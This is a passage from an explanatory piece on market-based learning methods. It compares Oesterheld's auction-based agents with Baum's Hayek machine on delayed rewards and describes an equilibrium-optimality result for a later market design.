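Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could instead promise the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and receive the money as the rewards arrive. But a hypothesis with a good 100-step plan would have to allow for the chance that a bad one outbids it at step 50 and ruins the plan. Oesterheld thought the approach would probably work but had not analysed it in detail.

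Older auction methods deal with delayed rewards in another way. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) places logical induction and BRIAs in a family of market-based learning methods, along with several methods from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns from rewards. In one of these RL methods, Eric Baum's Hayek machine, simple programs bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner.

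Suppose one move earns nothing but makes a reward of 1 available on the next move. A program that can collect the reward can bid 0.9 for the right to make the second move. The program that made the first move receives that 0.9, so it could bid up to 0.9 for its own turn. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, the first program could accurately promise only 0, because its own move earns nothing.

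Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report a proof that, in a later version of this market, the programs' bids and actions produce the best overall policy once they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no program can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The proof doesn't cover how the market reaches that equilibrium. The BRIA criterion covers the learning process from the first round, but only for immediate rewards.
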